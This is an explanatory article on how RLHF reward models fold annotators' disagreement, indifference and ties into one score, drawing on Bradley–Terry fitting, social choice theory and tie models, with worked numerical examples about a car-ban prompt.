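# How one reward model can represent disagreement and indifference among groups of annotators

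## From many people's comparisons to one score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called annotators compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that score highly. Annotators mostly agree on many tasks. For example, most would prefer a summary that includes the main point to one that leaves it out. On contested questions of politics, religion or manners, they may want opposite things, and some may not mind which answer the assistant gives, but the reward model still outputs one number per response.

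### Collecting the comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early large-scale use of the method, in which software agents learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward for the task. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. In some domains people found this easier than giving a clip an absolute score. Contractors could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded an "equally good" answer as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that a contractor could not compare.

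In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to InstructGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields up to 36 comparisons. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the team dropped the tied pairs before training. In a simpler design, the forced choice, the annotator must name one of two responses as better.

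Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That figure does not show how much of the disagreement came from mistakes, near-ties or real differences in values. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so the data usually do not show whether a second person would have answered differently. The team had also chosen its contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers' rankings, which probably removed some disagreement before the labelling began.

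### Fitting the score

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is their reward gap. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends on the reward gap alone:

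$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that an annotator picks $y$, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks $y$. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

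Training adjusts the network until the observed choices become as probable as possible under this formula. If $y^+$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one that lost, the quantity to minimise is the logistic loss, summed over all comparisons in the data:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big)$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. When annotators disagree about a pair, their labels therefore push the gap between the two scores in opposite directions, and the fit settles where the pushes cancel. For a single pair fitted alone, if a fraction $p$ of annotators choose $y$, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 0.85 when 70 out of 100 annotators choose $y$. A real reward model fits tens of thousands of prompts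 with one set of weights, so it rarely gives any single pair exactly this gap.

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues use this freedom to shift the scores so that answers written by their contractors average zero.

### Training the language model against the score

The last stage starts from a language model that can already answer prompts. In InstructGPT's case this was GPT-3 after further training on example answers that the contractors had written. Researchers call such a model the reference policy, a policy being a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of high-scoring responses, while a penalty holds the new policy $\pi$ near the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues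 (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the objective as follows:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the new policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over those responses. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as the new one shifts probability towards responses that the old one seldom gave. The penalty is there because a reward model makes mistakes, and unrestrained training against the score tends to exploit them. The number $\beta$ sets how far the policy may move, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Ouyang and colleagues place their coefficient on the penalty itself, so their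 $\beta$ works the other way round.)

If training reached the exact optimum, the new policy would have a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so when $\beta$ is large, even a small difference in score can change how often the assistant gives one answer instead of another.

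### Describing what annotators think

The formulas above treat an annotator as a source of choices. Philosophers and economists settled the definitions needed to describe what lies behind those choices long before RLHF. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) builds them from one relation, "at least as good as". An annotator strictly prefers $y$ to $y'$ if she finds $y$ at least as good as $y'$ but does not find $y'$ at least as good as $y$. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other, which means she judges them equally good. If she can't say that either is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable for her. The entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She has no ranking of the two losses, which is different from judging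 them equal. More thought would sometimes supply a ranking in such cases, but not always.

A weak order is a ranking that can include ties. Every pair is comparable, and if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Any list of scores produces a weak order, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A reward model can therefore represent a tie by giving two responses the same score, but it has no separate way to represent incomparability.

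A profile lists everyone's rankings. In the economist Kenneth Arrow's framework, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), it contains one weak order for each person. When the population is large, it is easier to group annotators who rank the responses the same way and list each group's ranking with its share of the population. These groups need not match age, nationality or party. The profile also gives the pairwise share of $y$ over $y'$, which is the fraction of the population that prefers $y$ to $y'$. Halpern and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator has that preference. A pair is a split if some annotators strictly prefer one response and others strictly prefer the other.

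Rankings leave out intensity, which is how much a person cares about the difference between two responses. Arrow excluded it deliberately because he held that it makes no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In his view, nobody can therefore say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference. Comparison labels also leave out intensity, since they record only which response a person preferred.

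### Why the fit is an act of aggregation

Suppose again that 70 labels out of 100 favour one response, and that the fitted gap is 0.85. One possible explanation is that this response really is better by a standard everyone shares, and each annotator has a 70% chance of seeing it. In that case, the gap estimates a real difference in quality, and more labels will make the estimate more accurate. Christiano and colleagues took a similar view when they allowed for errors by assuming that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. That assumption is sensible for judging whether a simulated robot has done a backflip.

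Or perhaps 70 annotators firmly prefer the first response and 30 firmly prefer the second, with no mistakes on either side, and all would give the same answer if asked again. The fitted gap is still 0.85, but it no longer measures how much better any annotator finds the first response. It combines their conflicting preferences in a way set by the training procedure. Halpern and colleagues argue that reward modelling becomes a form of preference aggregation once annotators inherently disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall balance of preference, so the labels alone cannot show whether a dataset contains such disagreement.

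With two responses, the scores estimate a real quantity, the share of the population that prefers one response to the other. With three or more, the shares may fit no set of scores. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic case in 1785. One person ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can match all these majorities, because each response would need a lower score than one of the others. A Bradley–Terry fit to the three rankings gives A, B and C equal scores, as it would if all three people were indifferent among the responses. When no scores fit the shares, the loss function determines which mismatches to accept in ordinary training. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, accordingly describe loss functions as implicit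 aggregation rules.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the score also depends on how developers sample comparisons, the model they assume for the labels, and the loss. Changing any of these can change the scores even if no annotator changes her mind. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) criticizes the resulting aggregation as opaque or flawed. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned their model to a specific group of people, and thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once.

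Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Choice Theory*, Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in the 18th century, and it grew rapidly in the 20th with the work of Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Theorists state properties that a fair or sensible rule should have and prove which rules have them. One such property is unanimity, which requires that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places that option higher. Arrow's theorem shows that, outside the simplest cases, no rule satisfies unanimity together with a short list of other plausible conditions. Theorists have also examined specific rules, including Borda's, which ranks options by their average pairwise share against the others, and Copeland's, which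 ranks them by the number of majority contests they win.

Reward modelling resembles voting, but Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out several differences. An election has a fixed list of candidates, theorists often assume that each voter ranks them all, and the aim is usually to find a winner. In RLHF, each annotator sees a small sample of the unlimited possible responses, and the aim is a function that can score responses nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig distinguish the problem of aggregating preferences from that of generalising to unseen responses, and they found that RLHF research had worked almost entirely on generalisation. A small example in which everyone's preferences are fully known leaves only the aggregation problem.

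### Three responses to a contested question

Take a prompt that asks whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, and three possible responses. Response P argues for one side, the ban. Response Q argues against it. Response N sets out the case for each side and recommends neither. The annotators fall into three groups:

- Group 1, 40% of the population, ranks P over N over Q.
- Group 2, 30%, ranks N over Q over P.
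- Group 3, 30%, is indifferent between P and N and ranks both over Q.

For every 100 annotators, the head-to-head counts are these:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against N | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| P against Q | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| N against Q | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All 100 annotators prefer N to Q, so any rule that respects unanimity must give N the higher score. Every annotator also has a preference between P and Q, but they disagree, and the larger group is more than twice the size of the smaller.

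The comparison between P and N is harder. Annotators are split here too, with 40 preferring P, 30 preferring N, and 30 judging the two responses equally good. More people prefer P than N, yet 60 of the 100 find N at least as good as P. The Bradley–Terry formula allows only two outcomes, whose probabilities add up to one, so it has no separate outcome for the 30 who are indifferent. The counts also don't measure how strong the preferences are. Group 1 may regard N as nearly as good as P while Group 2 finds P unacceptable, or the strong feelings may all be in Group 1.

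Training will still produce some reward gap between P and N. The gap is positive if the one-sided answer scores higher and negative if the balanced one does. A gap of zero gives both responses the same score, as if all 100 annotators had judged them equally good. What should the gap be?

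## What an even split in the labels can mean

Nobody can say what the reward gap between P and N should be without knowing what the annotators think, and a forced choice hides part of that. Suppose a developer shows two responses to 100 annotators, tells each of them to name the better one, and gets 50 votes for each. At least three kinds of population could have produced this record:

- Half of the annotators firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other. All of them would give the same answer tomorrow.
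- None of the annotators cares which response the assistant gives, so each picks one at random.
- Every annotator judges one response to be better, but her judgement is unsteady and favours each response half of the time.

A developer has good reason to treat these populations differently. Opposed camps may need different answers, people who do not care will accept either answer, and annotators whose judgements are unsteady may need clearer instructions. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard training treats all conflicting labels as noise around a shared truth. That assumption fits the unsteady annotators, but a developer cannot tell from a 50-50 split alone whether they produced it.

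### Three numbers for one pair of responses

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* uses three numbers to describe how a population stands on one pair of responses. It starts from an annotator's type, meaning the lasting features that affect her answer, such as her values or how she reads the instructions. An annotator of a given type, shown responses P and N, answers "P", "N" or "neither" with fixed probabilities. "Neither" covers every state of mind other than a strict preference. The type's probability of answering "neither" is $a$. Its lean, $m$, is its probability of answering "P" minus its probability of answering "N". The lean is 1 for someone who always prefers P, −1 for someone who always prefers N, and 0 for someone who has no preference or whose preference goes each way equally often.

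Averaging over the population gives the three numbers:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The aggregate preference $\mu$ is the pairwise share of P over N minus the pairwise share of N over P. The persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of the lean across annotators, so it is large when different people reliably favour different responses. The non-binary mass $\alpha$ is the fraction of answers that would be "neither" if the interface allowed it. All three populations with a 50–50 record have $\mu = 0$. The opposed camps have $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the people who do not care have $\tau = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, and the unsteady judges have $\tau = 0$ and $\alpha = 0$.

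Under a forced choice, the researchers assume, an annotator who would have answered "neither" tosses a fair coin. An annotator of a given type then picks P with probability

$$\frac{1-a+m}{2} + \frac{a}{2} = \frac{1+m}{2}$$

The $a$ cancels, and the average over the population is $(1+\mu)/2$. If the labels are anonymous, so that nobody can see which came from the same person, each label is a draw with this same probability. With enough labels, a developer can estimate $\mu$ as accurately as she likes, but $\tau$ and $\alpha$ do not affect the record.

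Knowing $\mu$ does put limits on the other two. A type cannot lean further than its chance of having a preference in the first place, so $|m| \le 1-a$, and averaging gives $|\mu| \le 1-\alpha$. Since $|m|$ is never above 1, $m^2$ is never larger than $|m|$, and so the average of $m^2$ is also at most $1-\alpha$. The variance $\tau$ is that average minus $\mu^2$. Together these give the feasible region:

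$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

The researchers prove that every point in this region belongs to some population with the same forced-choice record. If all annotators share one type, $\tau$ is 0. If the population contains only firm supporters of each side and people with no preference, $\tau$ is as large as possible. Mixing those two populations in different proportions gives every value in between.

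For P against N, 40 annotators in 100 prefer P, 30 prefer N and 30 are indifferent. That makes $\mu = 0.40 - 0.30 = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.30$. The average of $m^2$ is 0.70, because 70 annotators have a lean of 1 or −1 and the rest have a lean of 0, so $\tau = 0.70 - 0.01 = 0.69$. Forced choices would favour P 55% of the time, with 40 votes from those who prefer it and about 15 from coin tosses. Very different populations would give the same 55%:

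| Population of 100 | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Forced choices for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prefer P, 30 prefer N, 30 have no preference | 0.69 | 0.30 | 55% |
| 55 prefer P, 45 prefer N | 0.99 | 0 | 55% |
| 10 prefer P, 90 have no preference | 0.09 | 0.90 | 55% |
| All 100 waver, each choosing P 55% of the time | 0 | 0 | 55% |

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help distinguish opposed camps from indifferent annotators. When two populations give the same record, any test based only on that record has two error rates that add up to 100%. A test that recognises opposed camps 90% of the time would also mistake indifferent annotators for opposed camps 90% of the time. Forced choices on other prompts don't help either if a person's preferences on one prompt can occur with any preferences on another.

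The fair coin is also the most favourable assumption. Annotators with no preference may tend to pick the longer response, or the one on the left. If they pick P with probability $\lambda$, the recorded share becomes $\frac{1}{2}\big(1+\mu+(2\lambda-1)\alpha\big)$. Unless the coin is fair, many combinations of $\mu$ and $\alpha$ give the same share, so even a developer who knows $\lambda$ cannot recover $\mu$ from a divided record. For P against N, the recorded share could lie anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how the 30 indifferent annotators choose. If they chose N four times out of five, N would win by 54% to 46%, although more annotators prefer P. Shuffling the order of the responses would cancel a habit of picking the one on the left, but not the longer one.

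### Asking twice and allowing "neither"

Two changes to the questions supply the missing numbers. One is to put the same question to the same annotator twice. Firm supporters of P and N contradict each other but not themselves, while people who toss coins or waver do both. The chance that two forced choices disagree is

$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

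for two different annotators and for one annotator asked twice. The difference between the two is exactly $\tau/2$. For P against N, different annotators disagree 49.5% of the time. An annotator disagrees with herself 15% of the time, because the 30 indifferent people in every 100 contradict themselves in half of their repeats. The difference of 34.5 points gives $\tau = 0.69$. In the other populations in the table, different annotators also disagree 49.5% of the time, but self-contradiction ranges from 0% in the camps of 55 and 45 to 49.5% among the 100 who waver.

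The calculation works only if each annotator's second answer is a fresh choice. If the 30 indifferent annotators remembered their earlier picks and repeated them, nobody would contradict herself, and the estimate of $\tau$ would rise to 0.99. The developer would see what looked like two firm camps of 55 and 45. Spacing out the repeated questions or hiding them among others would reduce this risk.

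Repeated labels also do not determine $\alpha$. With $\mu = 0.10$ and $\tau = 0.69$, $\alpha$ could be anything from 0 to 0.30, because 30 people who waver evenly between P and N produce the same pairs of answers as 30 people with no preference.

The other change is to let annotators answer "neither". The fraction who do so is $\alpha$, and the difference between the votes for P and for N is still $\mu$. Now $\tau$ is undetermined instead, and could be anywhere from 0 to 0.69. A count of 40 for P, 30 for N and 30 for "neither" could come from the three groups in the example, or from 100 identical people who each answer "P" 40% of the time, "N" 30% and "neither" 30%. A developer who collects both kinds of data can work out all three numbers. If she also allows "neither" in the repeated questions, she can see whether the same people decline to choose each time.

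The researchers checked this in a simulation, with no human annotators and no reward model. They created 360 synthetic pairs, 120 for each of three actions a developer might take:

- To denoise is to treat the disagreement as error and average it away. In these pairs both $\tau$ and $\alpha$ were 0.02.
- To personalize is to give different users different answers. In these pairs $\tau$ was 0.35 and $\alpha$ was 0.02.
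- To query is to collect richer feedback, or to hold off deciding. In these pairs $\tau$ was 0.02 and $\alpha$ was 0.35.

All three groups had the same set of values for $\mu$, so the forced choices gave no information about the right action. Each pair had 512 forced choices, between 2 and 64 repeated questions, and an equal number of answers with "neither" allowed. The decision rule was to query if the estimate of $\alpha$ exceeded 0.15, otherwise to personalize if the estimate of $\tau$ exceeded 0.15, and otherwise to denoise. With forced choices alone, the researchers used a baseline that always denoised, which is right for a third of the pairs. Adding repeated questions identified the pairs to personalize but not the pairs to query. Adding "neither" identified the pairs to query but could not separate the other two groups, so recovering all three groups required both additions.

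The synthetic labels came from the same equations as the proofs, so the simulation tests the algebra and the sample sizes but provides little evidence about how people answer. It also shows that the method needs a lot of data. By the researchers' variance formula, 64 repeats give a standard error of about 0.12 in the estimate of $\tau$, nearly as large as the 0.13 gap between the low value and the threshold. To guarantee a 95% probability of getting all 360 pairs right, their worst-case bound requires about 20,000 repeats per pair. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single label each, so a developer could realistically run such checks only on a small sample of prompts.

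The decision rule checks $\alpha$ before persistent disagreement. P against N has an $\alpha$ of 0.30, so the rule is to query, even though the persistent disagreement is far above the threshold for personalizing. The researchers call this the conservative choice. A high $\tau$ also doesn't show why people differ, because annotators can disagree persistently when they have different values or when they share the same values but read the instructions differently.

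### What answers to other questions add

Asking hundreds of people about every pair would be unnecessary if each person's preferences followed a pattern across prompts. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume such a pattern and work out how many answers they need from each person. They represent each prompt and response together as an embedding $\phi$, a list of $d$ numbers. Each annotator has a list of weights $\theta$, and her utility for the response is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi$. She prefers the first of two responses if $\theta \cdot (\phi_1 - \phi_2)$ is positive.

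Ge and colleagues' other main assumption is that, for any direction $q$ in the embedding space, the developer can find a prompt and two responses that differ in exactly that direction. This may not hold for real prompts. They present their positive results as a theoretical upper limit and leave generating such prompts and responses as an engineering problem.

Under these assumptions, one anonymous comparison per annotator is enough to find the average weights $\bar\theta$. If a single annotator could answer a question in every direction, the directions in which she answered "yes" would average out to an arrow along her own $\theta$. Nobody can answer that many questions, but a large population can share them out. If $Q(q)$ is the share of annotators who answer "yes" in direction $q$, then

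$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big]$$

where $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions. The average utility of any response is $\bar\theta \cdot \phi$, so the developer can find the response with the highest average.

The same data do not show how widely utilities vary around that average, which matters for any welfare measure that penalizes spread. Ge and colleagues prove this with an even split. Half of the annotators have weights close to some $\theta$, and the other half have the opposite weights. Every question then divides them 50–50, whatever $\theta$ is, and every response has an average utility of zero. The labels from a town divided only over banning cars would therefore look the same as those from a town divided only over whether the assistant should write formally or casually. Yet a strongly worded case for the ban would delight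 half of the first town and annoy the other half, while hardly anyone in the second town would mind.

The developer can tell the towns apart by asking each person two questions and recording which answers came from the same person. The first question is a choice between a formal case for the ban and a casual case against it. The second is a choice between a casual case for the ban and a formal case against it. Each question on its own divides both towns evenly. But in the town divided over cars, each person takes the same side on the ban both times, while in the town divided over tone, each person picks the same tone both times and so switches sides on the ban.

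Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of weights, meaning that no two different distributions give the same pattern of answers. Single answers determine the averages of all odd-degree products of weights, such as $\theta_1$ or $\theta_1\theta_2\theta_3$. They miss the spread, which depends on even-degree products such as $\theta_1^2$, because opposite weights cancel in odd powers but not in even ones. Pairs of answers from the same person determine the even-degree averages, since a product of two odd-degree terms has an even degree. Recovering the finer details from two comparisons each takes more annotators than it would if each annotator answered more questions.

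A graded comparison, which asks whether the annotator strongly prefers one response, can also distinguish disagreement from indifference, with only one question per annotator. She answers "yes" only if the difference in utility reaches some threshold. In the town divided over cars, half of the people would strongly prefer a case for the ban to a case against it, but nobody would strongly prefer a formal answer to a casual one. For almost every threshold, one graded comparison per annotator identifies the full distribution, and any threshold identifies the average and the spread. This result requires an even wider range of questions, because the developer must control how far apart the two responses are and in which direction they differ.

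I would be a mistake to read these theorems as a way of measuring how much people care.

Ge and colleagues scale every annotator's list of weights to the same length. This assumes that everyone cares equally much overall and means the same thing by "strongly". Arrow objected to comparisons of this kind between people, and the scaling does not resolve his objection. The model also has little room for indifference, because the researchers spread the weights smoothly over all directions, which makes the chance that an annotator finds two different responses exactly equal zero. Their main proofs assume that annotators answer without error, but the researchers report that the results for several comparisons also hold for noisy answers, such as those of the Bradley–Terry model.

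In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis studied a related problem in which the population consists of hidden types with different preferences. According to the summary in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, they show that binary comparisons do not identify these types, but ternary or other ranking-based answers can. "Ternary" here means ranking three responses, not adding "neither" as a third option.

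Full rankings can distinguish populations that anonymous pairwise comparisons cannot. In one population, half of the people rank three responses P over N over Q, and half rank them Q over N over P. In another, half rank them N over P over Q, and half rank them Q over P over N. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but everyone in the first puts N in the middle and everyone in the second puts P there.

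These results rest on different models, so the number of answers a developer needs from each person depends on which assumptions she accepts. Ge and colleagues still see broad agreement among the theoretical papers that the standard data are not enough to learn how a population varies.

### Indifference and conflict within one person

An annotator who answers "neither" may not care, or she may care a great deal and be unable to decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model the difference by giving each person several priorities, each of which ranks the possible decision rules differently. In their trolley example, a rule determines which of two things a runaway trolley will hit. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, none of the person's priorities gives her a meaningful reason to spare either, so she is indifferent.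 If it is between her mother and 1,000 strangers, protecting her family and saving the most lives give her strong reasons for opposite answers, a state Flanigan and Si call conflict.

McElfresh and colleagues proposed several formal models of indecision in 2021. As Flanigan and Si describe them, some depend on how desirable the options are and others on how far apart they are, and all take the utility of each option as given. Flanigan and Si's notion of indifference is close to one of the desirability models, and their notion of conflict combines features of both kinds. Their main addition is to explain indecision as the result of priorities that favour different choices.

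A single score loses this distinction. An annotator might want the assistant to be frank about the harm cars do and also to stay out of politics. If frankness counts 3 points in favour of P and neutrality counts 3 points in favour of N, the total difference is zero, the same as for someone with no view on either matter. The Bradley–Terry model gives both people a 50% chance of choosing P. Flanigan and Si prove that score-based models of this family are the special case of their own model in which all the reasons are combined into one difference in score, and any indecision is treated as noise between two decisive answers.

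Apparent noise may also come from priorities that no single comparison can capture, because they concern how a rule behaves across many cases. Treating groups equally is one such priority, and not harming one group disproportionately is another. An annotator who wants the assistant to be equally generous to both sides of politics might favour a left-leaning answer on one prompt and a right-leaning answer on the next, depending on what she thinks the assistant does elsewhere. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons of single cases can completely miss the strongest priorities of this kind, and suggest that such priorities could explain some of the apparent inconsistency in preference data.

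They also simulated the effects of forcing people to choose. An algorithm selected informative questions to learn one person's preferences, in a setting where the relevant features were already known. When forced to choose, the simulated people settled their indecision in ways the algorithm did not account for, such as at random, with a bias, or by a fixed order of priorities. The resulting errors were large on some measures of accuracy and modest on others. When the simulated people could report conflict and indifference instead, the algorithm needed considerably fewer questions. Even a general report of indecision, which did not distinguish the two, could speed up learning substantially. One reason is that such a report, unlike a forced answer, indicates that the case is close to the boundary between choosing one option and the other.

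These gains come from simulated individuals making fairly simple decisions. Flanigan and Si chose such tasks for their examples because a person can more easily picture the whole rule. They argue that the concern applies wherever developers use pairwise comparisons as evidence of what people value, including in language models. We don't yet know how much a developer would gain if real annotators comparing long written answers reported when they were undecided.

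A general report of indecision is enough to speed up learning, but it does not show what kind of indecision the annotator had. If the 30 annotators of Group 3 answered "about the same" for P and N, their labels would look the same as those of 30 people torn between frankness and neutrality, or of 30 who refused to judge a political question. In the terms of *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a merged label gives only the total $\alpha$. Separate answers for "equally good" and "cannot compare", like those in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 interface, would show how much of the total belongs to each, if annotators used them as intended.

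## Recording ties and fitting a score to them

Suppose the interface lets annotators answer "about the same", and all 30 members of Group 3 give that answer when they compare P with N. The developer then has 40 votes for P, 30 for N and 30 tie labels. The Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes, so she must decide how to handle the tie labels before fitting a score, and her decision changes the reward gap.

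### Forbidding, dropping and halving ties

If a developer forbids ties, the 30 annotators must choose. If they toss fair coins, P wins 55 to 45 on average, and the fitted gap is $\log(55/45)$, or 0.201 in P's favour. But N is probably the longer response, since it sets out both sides of the argument. If all 30 pick N because they habitually favour longer answers, N wins 60 to 40 and the gap is −0.405, so the habit alone reverses the result. If all 30 picked P, the gap would be 0.847.

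Many developers instead drop tied pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers also discarded pairs of similar responses, and that Qwen2's developers kept only the best and worst of several sampled responses. Without the 30 tie labels, P leads 40 to 30 and the gap is $\log(40/30)$, or 0.288.

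One argument for dropping ties is that it leaves the choice to the people who care, since an indifferent annotator loses nothing either way. But the gap between the scores then doesn't depend on how many annotators are indifferent. If 2 people in 100 preferred P, 1 preferred N and 97 were indifferent, the gap would be $\log 2$, or 0.693. That is more than twice the gap from the 40 and 30, even though only three people had a preference.

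Counting a tie as half a win for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did, keeps the indifferent annotators in the data. P then leads 55 to 45 and the score gap is 0.201, the same as if fair coin tosses had split the ties evenly, but without the random variation. If 2 annotators prefer P, 1 prefers the other response and 97 are indifferent, the gap shrinks to 0.020.

How the developer handles ties matters because a response's probability under the optimal policy grows exponentially with its score. Suppose $\beta = 10$, as in some of the experiments below, and the reference policy gives P and N equally often. The optimal policy then gives P about 18 times as often as N if the developer drops the ties, and about 7 times as often if she counts each tie as half a win. If she forbids ties and the indifferent annotators all pick N, it gives N about 58 times as often as P.

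### Modelling a tie as a third outcome

The remaining treatment replaces the Bradley–Terry model with one that gives ties their own probability. Statisticians developed two such models decades before RLHF.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published theirs in 1967. As Chen and colleagues explain, Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge whose perception is not sharp enough will miss small differences. In their model she perceives the true difference plus some random noise, and she declares a tie unless the perceived difference is larger than a threshold $\eta$. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. The probabilities are

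$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma(\Delta - \eta), \qquad P(y' \succ y) = \sigma(-\Delta - \eta)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\eta} - 1)\,\sigma(\Delta - \eta)\,\sigma(-\Delta - \eta)$$

With $\eta = 0$ there are no ties, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. A higher threshold makes ties more common at every gap. To match the labels for P against N, the developer needs $\sigma(\Delta - \eta) = 0.40$ and $\sigma(-\Delta - \eta) = 0.30$, so $\Delta - \eta = -0.405$ and $-\Delta - \eta = -0.847$. Solving these gives a gap of $\Delta = 0.221$ and a threshold of $\eta = 0.626$.

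Roger Davidson took a different route in 1970. He wanted to keep a principle known as Luce's choice axiom, which here requires the odds of a win for $y$ over a win for $y'$ to be exactly $e^{\Delta}$. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. In the form that *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses, with numerator and denominator divided by a common factor, his model is

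$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + \nu}$$

The tie parameter $\nu$ describes how common ties are, and Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that it is the only parameter Davidson added. Two responses with equal scores tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$. For P against N, $e^{\Delta}$ must equal 40/30, so the gap is 0.288, and $\nu = 30/\sqrt{40 \times 30} = 0.866$. (Chen and colleagues write $2\nu$ where this formula has $\nu$, so their value would be 0.433.)

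| Treatment of the 30 tie labels | Gap between P and N | Tie parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid ties, all 30 pick N | −0.405 | none |
| Forbid ties, fair coin tosses | 0.201 | none |
| Drop the tied labels | 0.288 | none |
| Half a win for each response | 0.201 | none |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.221 | $\eta = 0.626$ |
| Davidson | 0.288 | $\nu = 0.866$ |

Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping the ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that this happens because the model separates whether a comparison ends in a tie from which response wins if it doesn't. For an isolated pair, the tie labels determine $\nu$ and the other votes determine the gap. Rao and Kupper's threshold affects both the chance of a tie and which response wins otherwise. Among annotators who choose, it gives the better response a larger advantage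 than the Bradley–Terry formula would at the same gap, so a smaller gap can explain a 40–30 lead.

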